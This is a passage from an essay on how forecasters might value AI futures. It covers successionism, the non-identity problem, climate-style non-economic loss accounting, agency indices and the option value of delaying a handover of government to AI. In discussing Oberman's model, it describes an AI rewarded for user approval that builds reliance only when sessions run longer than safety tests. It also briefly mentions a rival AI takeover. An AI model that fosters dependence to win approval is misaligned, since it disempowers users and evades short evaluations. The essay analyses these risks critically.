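Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues that this is bound to happen. He reasons that no single authority can stop the research everywhere, that researchers will eventually build systems more intelligent than people, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He thinks we could regard such systems as our offspring and be proud of them.

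The economist Robin Hanson argues that our biological descendants will probably have values we would find strange, just as people from a thousand years ago would find us strange. If we accept them as heirs anyway, he sees little reason to reject AI descendants for having different values. Mira doesn't care about voting or human friends, so she may already have less in common with her grandmother than some AI systems do.

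Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, as death is. The appeal to offspring also depends on whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, a galaxy full of them might contain nobody whose life goes well. If they do, hedonists who accept the total view may find succession hard to oppose, since digital minds could be happier and far more numerous. But people alive today would still have a claim not to be pushed aside, just as parents who love their children don't owe them the house they still live in. Ball's defence of human primacy similarly rests on people's standing, which they keep even if AI systems are more intelligent.

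Hanson's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because children usually learn their values over decades from people who love them, argue with them and live alongside them, while a company can train an AI in months for its own reasons. Slow change gives each generation a chance to object. Succession could also happen through rules that sound fair. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if digital beings could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters. A digital population that started at one million and doubled every year would pass eight billion in 13 years.

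### Would anyone be worse off?

Someone who rejects both the total view and successionism may hold a person-affecting view, on which we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, the chance to create trillions of happy people or machines gives us no reason to sacrifice anyone alive today. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence used a similar standard. A person-affecting view can still take the distant future into account, because if medicine let people live for centuries, many of those who voted on the handover would still be living with it long after Mira's birth.

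Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A handover of government would change where people lived, what they did and whom they met, and before long it would change who was born. Without the handover, Mira would never have existed, and her parents might have had a different daughter, Noor, or no children at all.

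Suppose Mira's life in the AI-run town is worth 60 and Noor's life in a self-governing town would have been worth 80. The handover hasn't made Mira worse off, because without it she would never have been born. Noor doesn't exist, so she isn't worse off either. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to regret the handover for the sake of anyone born well after it. Yet if every child born after 2045 had a life worth 60 when different children could have had lives worth 80, most people would think something had gone wrong.

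Parfit responded that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have lower well-being than others would have had. This settles the case of Mira and Noor, but it doesn't cover cases where the numbers differ, and advanced AI could easily change how many people there are. Another response is that Mira may have a complaint even though she is no worse off. If she is entitled to a say in who governs her, the people who made the handover permanent have wronged her, much as parents would wrong a child they had only to sell her labour, even if she was glad to be alive.

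The non-identity problem also makes "loss" an awkward word for what happens to Mira, who never had the vote or the choir that her grandmother lost. When a forecaster calls the town worse, she is comparing the lives of people born later with the lives that other people would have had, or with what she thinks anyone is entitled to.

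## How should a forecast record these losses?

A forecaster can write down what has changed in Mira's town, for whom, and how far her verdict depends on her own values, even though she may never settle whether the town is worse than one today. Climate researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. If the sea submerges a village on a Pacific island, an insurer can price the houses, but not the graveyard or the friendships that end when neighbours move to different cities.

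### How climate assessments do it

Officials working under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) call such harms non-economic losses. A synopsis of their 2013 technical paper, *Non-Economic Losses in the Context of the Work Programme*, defines economic losses as losses of things people commonly trade in markets, and non-economic losses as all other losses. The updated paper, *Non-Economic Losses* (2024), gives examples of losses to individuals (life, health, mobility), societies (territory, heritage, local knowledge, identity) and the environment (species and what ecosystems do for people).

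Serdeczny, a researcher on these losses, adds that the people affected must still experience the change as a loss. That rule suits a village just lost to the sea, but it would work poorly for long-range forecasts. Mira doesn't experience any loss, so her lack of a vote would no longer be recorded once everyone who remembered voting had died.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments, covered these losses in its 2022 report. The chapter *Poverty, Livelihoods and Sustainable Development* (Birkmann, Liwenga and colleagues, 2022) uses categories from Serdeczny, Waters and Chan (2016), one of which is "agency and identity". It presents documented cases of loss on a world map, along with the strength of the evidence. It includes numbers where they are available. After a landslide in Nepal that killed 156 people, for example, about 68% of those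 interviewed reported mental stress, such as fear of another landslide. Other losses are described only in words, such as the lost sense of belonging among people from the Bangladeshi coast who moved to a slum in Dhaka. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in poorer countries.

The outline of the next IPCC report, *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group II Contribution* (2026), goes further by listing non-economic losses among the standard topics for every regional and thematic chapter. Authors therefore can't easily leave them to a specialist chapter.

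IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, published an assessment in 2022 of how people value nature. It distinguishes instrumental value (nature's usefulness to people), intrinsic value (its worth apart from people) and relational value (people's ties to particular places, and to one another through those places). A river might supply drinking water, matter in its own right, and be where a family has always scattered the ashes of its dead. The assessment also notes that each valuation method captures some of these values and misses others. A forecaster who asks only what people would pay for the river has therefore partly decided which values will appear in the forecast.

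The UNFCCC's 2013 paper describes four methods. Analysts can put a price on the loss, score each option on several criteria and weight the scores, build an index, or set out the effects in a table and let the decision makers weigh them. A British climate risk assessment came closest to the last method. It described hundreds of risks, some in pounds, some in natural units such as the number of people harmed, and some only in words, then rated each low, medium or high. The UNFCCC synopsis recommends using several measures instead of one number for "total non-economic loss".

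Critics disagree about what is wrong with this work. Dunne and Chandrasekhar quote a 2019 review that says such losses "cannot and perhaps should not be quantified", and whose own list includes human dignity and "order in the world". The Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Submission to Inform the UNFCCC's NELs Technical Paper 2023* (2023) objects to the convention's list of types of loss. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Loss and Damage to Cultural Heritage Goes Largely Ignored* says researchers have given heritage too little attention. Climate Analytics (2022), a research institute, says the IPCC made limited use of the research on loss and damage, though it considers the 2022 report the most robust assessment so far. Lengthening a list to avoid omissions adds losses that nobody knows how to measure. It seems best to keep the list open and allow blank entries, which at least show readers that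 someone considered those losses.

AI forecasters have no such list. When CFG built its five scenarios, it began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research and whether one developer has a clear lead. None of the factors it lists measures people's agency, culture or relationships. It considered job losses but set them aside as "downstream", because they depend on what AI systems can do. That is a sensible way to choose the factors that drive a scenario. But nearly everything people value for its own sake depends on other factors, so forecasters need a second list for judging the scenario once they have written it.

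### What to write down

For each loss, the forecaster could answer seven questions:

1. What could people observe that would show the loss had happened?
2. Who bears it, including people who never used AI?
3. Did they choose it, and did they choose it separately or together?
4. Can they leave, and what would they give up by leaving?
5. Can they reverse it, by when, and who would have to agree?
6. How likely is it, and by what date?
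7. How bad would it be on several moral views, and which assumption would change the verdict?

In the valley whose 400 people are the only speakers of their language, a forecaster might count the children under ten who speak it every day with other children. If there are 60 now, she might record a 50% chance that there will be fewer than ten by 2045. She might also record that the speakers and their descendants bear most of the loss, that each family chose separately, and that a family can move, though nobody speaks the language elsewhere. People could revive it fairly easily while fluent adults are alive, perhaps until 2080.

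These answers don't measure how bad the loss would be. That depends partly on whether a language matters apart from its speakers' welfare, and two colleagues who disagree about that can still agree on the 50% figure.

Forecasters who score and weight their criteria can report the weight at which the ranking changes. Suppose one future scores 9 out of 10 for income and 3 for collective control, and another scores 5 and 8. The first ranks higher if income gets more than about 56% of the weight. This threshold is more useful to readers than a total based on someone else's weights, because they can judge whether they would give income more or less than that.

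### Counting lost control once

Losing control can be bad in itself and can also lead to other harms, so a forecast can easily count some of the damage twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks that handing government to an AI brings a 30% chance of later poverty. She values that poverty at −40, so the expected harm is −12. She then asks people how bad it would be to lose control of their government, and their average answer is −32. Adding the two gives −44, which counts the risk of poverty twice if people already included it in their answers.

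But people may have said −32 partly because they were afraid of becoming poor. She should also ask how bad the loss would be if they knew for certain that the AI would always provide for them. If they now say −20, the other −12 comes from the fear of poverty, and the right total is still −32. She would also be counting the risk of poverty twice if her forecast of average income already included the futures in which people became poor, and she then subtracted another 12 for it.

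Including both the −12 and the −20 isn't double counting, because someone can reasonably mind being powerless as well as being poor. A hedonist would count the loss of control itself as zero instead of −20, and add only any distress it caused.

The UNFCCC paper calls losses "cascading" when one leads to another, as when people who lose their land also lose cultural practices, social cohesion and a sense of control. A forecaster can handle cascades by giving each harm its own row, recording its value only there, and noting which other rows make it more likely.

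### Two attempts to measure agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) separates how much agency people have from the chance that they will lose it for good. The amount of agency is H, which runs from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. Influence here means people's practical ability to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the rules that govern AI. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that a hazardous process is under way.

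Suppose one country has suspended elections during a war. H is 0.3, but Q is 0.95 because everyone expects elections to return. In another country, people still vote and H is 0.8, but their government is about to make a handover that it may never be able to undo, and Q is 0.5. Anyone who looked only at H would worry more about the first country, although its risk of permanent loss is 5% and the second country's is 50%. If the handover has only a 40% chance of going ahead, the second country's overall risk from it is 20%.

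Sienicki and Sienicki say that the scale from 0 to 1 is uncalibrated and shows only a direction. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is spread, so a country where half the people have all the influence could score the same as one where everyone has some. Permanence is also hard to show, because people who haven't regained control by 2060 may still do so later. For now, a forecaster would do better to ask whether voters can replace the people or systems that govern them, and how likely it is that by a given date they will have no realistic way to get that power back.

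Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from August, considers an AI that can only give advice. A person follows the advice in some fraction of what they do, ε (epsilon), and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. That fraction changes over time:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 5% a week and δ is 1%, someone who starts by following none of the advice will follow it 44% of the time after twelve weeks and 80% after a year. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

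His index of disempowerment is what the person could have attained without the AI minus what they can expect on their current path, judged by what they wanted at the start. Suppose a woman could have reached 70 points of well-being by herself and now expects 80. Her index is −10, so she seems better off. But the AI may already have led her into a situation where she could reach only 65 alone, a loss of 5 points. She may also now rely on it so heavily that she could guarantee herself only 45 if it gave the worst possible advice, a loss of another 20. The index adds these two losses, then subtracts the 35 points she gains because the AI treats her well.

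The guarantee of 45 matters most to someone who cares about non-domination, and Oberman draws on Pettit in defining it. A slave with a kind master might also have a negative index and a very low guarantee. Forecasters should therefore report both the index and the guarantee.

Oberman acknowledges that the index always compares people with their original unaided selves, although skills fade when people stop using them. It also leaves out changes in what people want, which are the main difficulty in Mira's case. And the model has no place for someone who uses the advice to form her own plan. Its most practical lesson is that a safety test shorter than real use could completely miss an AI's tendency to build reliance. In one worked example, an AI rewarded for users' approval does best by never building reliance when sessions last fifteen exchanges, but by building it when they last sixteen.

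### What waiting is worth

Whether people can reverse a decision affects when they should make it. Suppose a country could hand its government to an AI permanently. There is a 0.7 probability that this turns out well, which is worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that it turns out badly, which is worth −20. Staying as it is counts as 0. Handing over now has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

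Now suppose the country can wait, at a cost of 2, and find out which case holds. It then hands over only in the good case, and the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 2 = +5

Waiting is better than handing over now unless the loss from waiting is more than 6. The advantage comes from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

If waiting reveals nothing, the country loses 2 by waiting and then faces the same gamble, for a total value of −1, so it should hand over now or not at all. Most waiting would reveal something without settling the question. Suppose the country runs trials that identify the true case 80% of the time, whichever it is, and hands over only if they look good. Waiting is then worth 2.4. If the trials are right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth −0.2, and handing over at once is better. The trials need to be right at least about 69% of the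 time to justify the delay. A forecaster who recommends a pause should therefore say what people would learn during it.

The choice also depends on moral views, because the −20 includes a judgement about how bad it is to permanently lose control. If waiting reduces the value by 2 and reveals everything, it remains the better choice as long as the bad case is worse than about −6.7, so people who disagree widely about the value of control could still agree to wait.

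Two other changes would favour acting sooner. If the country could learn by trying, taking its government back after a bad handover, and the bad case was therefore worth only −3, handing over now would be worth 6.1, more than waiting. The country should also hand over now if waiting carries more than about a 15% chance that a rival's AI takes over in the meantime, at a value of −20, and handing over now would prevent that.

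### Leaving, and deciding later

A forecaster can sometimes avoid deciding whose values are right. If Mira can move to a town that governs itself, and her grandmother can stay in one, nobody has to decide which town is better. The forecaster can record how many people move each way, how many come back, and whether those who leave keep their income.

Someone has to stop a town, or the AI that runs it, from preventing people from leaving. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody could be allowed to leave this enforcer's authority. Liberals have long accepted the state in that role, but an enforcer that could overrule a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any state. It would also have to judge difficult cases, such as a town that teaches its children that everybody outside is wicked. Interfering would override the parents, but leaving the town alone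 might deny the children a real choice to leave.

The freedom to leave is also worth less when what someone values depends on other people. A singer can leave a town whose choir has closed, but she can't take the other singers with her. And if ambitious young people keep moving to the richest towns, the other towns could disappear even if nobody forces anyone to go. A forecaster should therefore record whether the alternatives still exist as well as whether people may choose them.

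Another approach is to aim for a "way station", such as MacAskill's viatopia, where people avoid permanent choices until they know more. People who disagree about the best final outcome might agree on this. But the essay notes that making the world safe enough to wait could require huge, irreversible decisions, such as who governs the world, and these are the decisions people wanted to postpone. The institutions that keep options open could also become permanent, and it is unclear who would decide when the waiting was over. A forecaster can at least say which decisions remain open, until when, and who has the power to settle them.

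### Plan A as an example

The table applies the procedure to some of the losses that Plan A could bring. The indicators are only suggestions.

| Loss | Indicator | Who bears it | Did they choose it? | Can they leave or reverse it? | Chance, if the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over coups and nuclear launches | Whether any procedure could return these powers to people | Today's leaders directly; everyone else through them | Governments did; later generations didn't | Leaving wouldn't help much; reversal is unclear | Part of the plan |
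| Being needed at work | Share of adults who do something that others rely on | Mostly people who valued their jobs | Some would; others would have stayed | They can work unpaid, but machines may do it better | High: 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 |
| An income that governments can't stop | Share of household income that comes from the dividend | Nearly everyone; most of all people who own little | Only through politics | Only if they have savings or other income | High, since the dividend replaces most wages |
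| Friendships and care | Hours with other people; how many could call someone at night | Isolated people, and friends of heavy AI users | Partly | Often, if the other people are still available | Not stated |
| Small languages and crafts | Number of children learning from a skilled adult | Practitioners and their descendants | Separately, not together | Only while skilled people are alive | Not stated |

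Kokotajlo's estimate of 5–20% is for something like the whole plan, so the last column shows the chance of each loss, assuming the plan happens. A forecaster could add something new in the two entries marked "not stated".

Different moral views lead to different verdicts on the plan, and each verdict depends on different facts. Going by the surveys of income and happiness, the dividend's growth might add about 7½ points out of 100 to average happiness. Counting only this gain, a hedonist would reject the plan if losing useful work lowered average happiness by more than 7½ points. But she would also count the wars prevented and the years of life added, which could easily matter more. Nussbaum thinks that wealth can't make up for too little political control, so the first row matters most to her verdict, which could change if people could revise the terms of the handover. Desire theorists need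 to know how many people want to keep their jobs and their say in government, and whether they wanted these things before anyone offered them the dividend.

Someone who thinks income and agency can partly replace each other has to estimate how easily they do so. In the earlier worked example, people lose three-quarters of their agency, and the verdict reverses if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.69. But Plan A might reduce agency by much less than three-quarters. The record would help because people would have to argue about how much agency the plan takes away before they argue about what agency is worth.

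### Do values contaminate the predictions?

A sceptic might say that people can't keep probability separate from value. Forecasters count the children who speak a language, rather than something else, because languages seem more important. People who dread an outcome may also overestimate its probability, and those who want Plan A to succeed may underestimate its risks.

People's values affect what they choose to count, but needn't affect the result once they have fixed an indicator. A linguist and an economist can agree on how many children speak the valley's language, even if the linguist mourns its decline and the economist would be glad to see everyone speak the national one. "Disempowerment" is a poor indicator because it both describes a situation and condemns it. "No legal procedure by which voters can replace the council" is better. The IPCC similarly writes "losses and damages" in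 lower case for the harm itself and "Loss and Damage" with capitals for the political debate about it, as Thomas (2022) explains in *Losses and damages associated with slow-onset impacts of climate change*.

Forecasters can reduce the remaining bias by having one group estimate the probabilities and another judge the values, and by letting critics add rows before anyone fills them in. They can also score the probabilities once the outcomes are known. If people who dread a loss keep overestimating its chances, readers can discount their next forecasts.

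### Do the indicators give false precision?

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. The UNFCCC synopsis mentions a study that put the health cost of a certain rise in Singapore's air pollution at about $3.75 billion. Part of that figure depended on what people in other studies would pay to reduce their risk of dying early. A count of the hours someone spends with friends may look just as solid, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone would visit them in hospital. Indicators also become less reliable when people are rewarded for improving them. A council required to provide five hours of human visits a week may meet the target by sending a different stranger every day.

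This is a strong objection to adding everything up into one score, and to figures such as "agency: 0.62" on an uncalibrated scale. It is weaker against counting things in their own units, with a range where the count is uncertain. A forecaster who writes "between 5 and 20 children still speak the language" isn't claiming to measure what the language means to them. Where nobody can count the loss, she can describe a case, as the IPCC does, or rate the loss low, medium or high and explain what counts as each.

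Leaving the losses out of a forecast would be even less precise than giving a rough range, since many readers would in effect give them a weight of zero. A rough range with its reasons would also be easier to correct, because readers who disagree could say which part is wrong.
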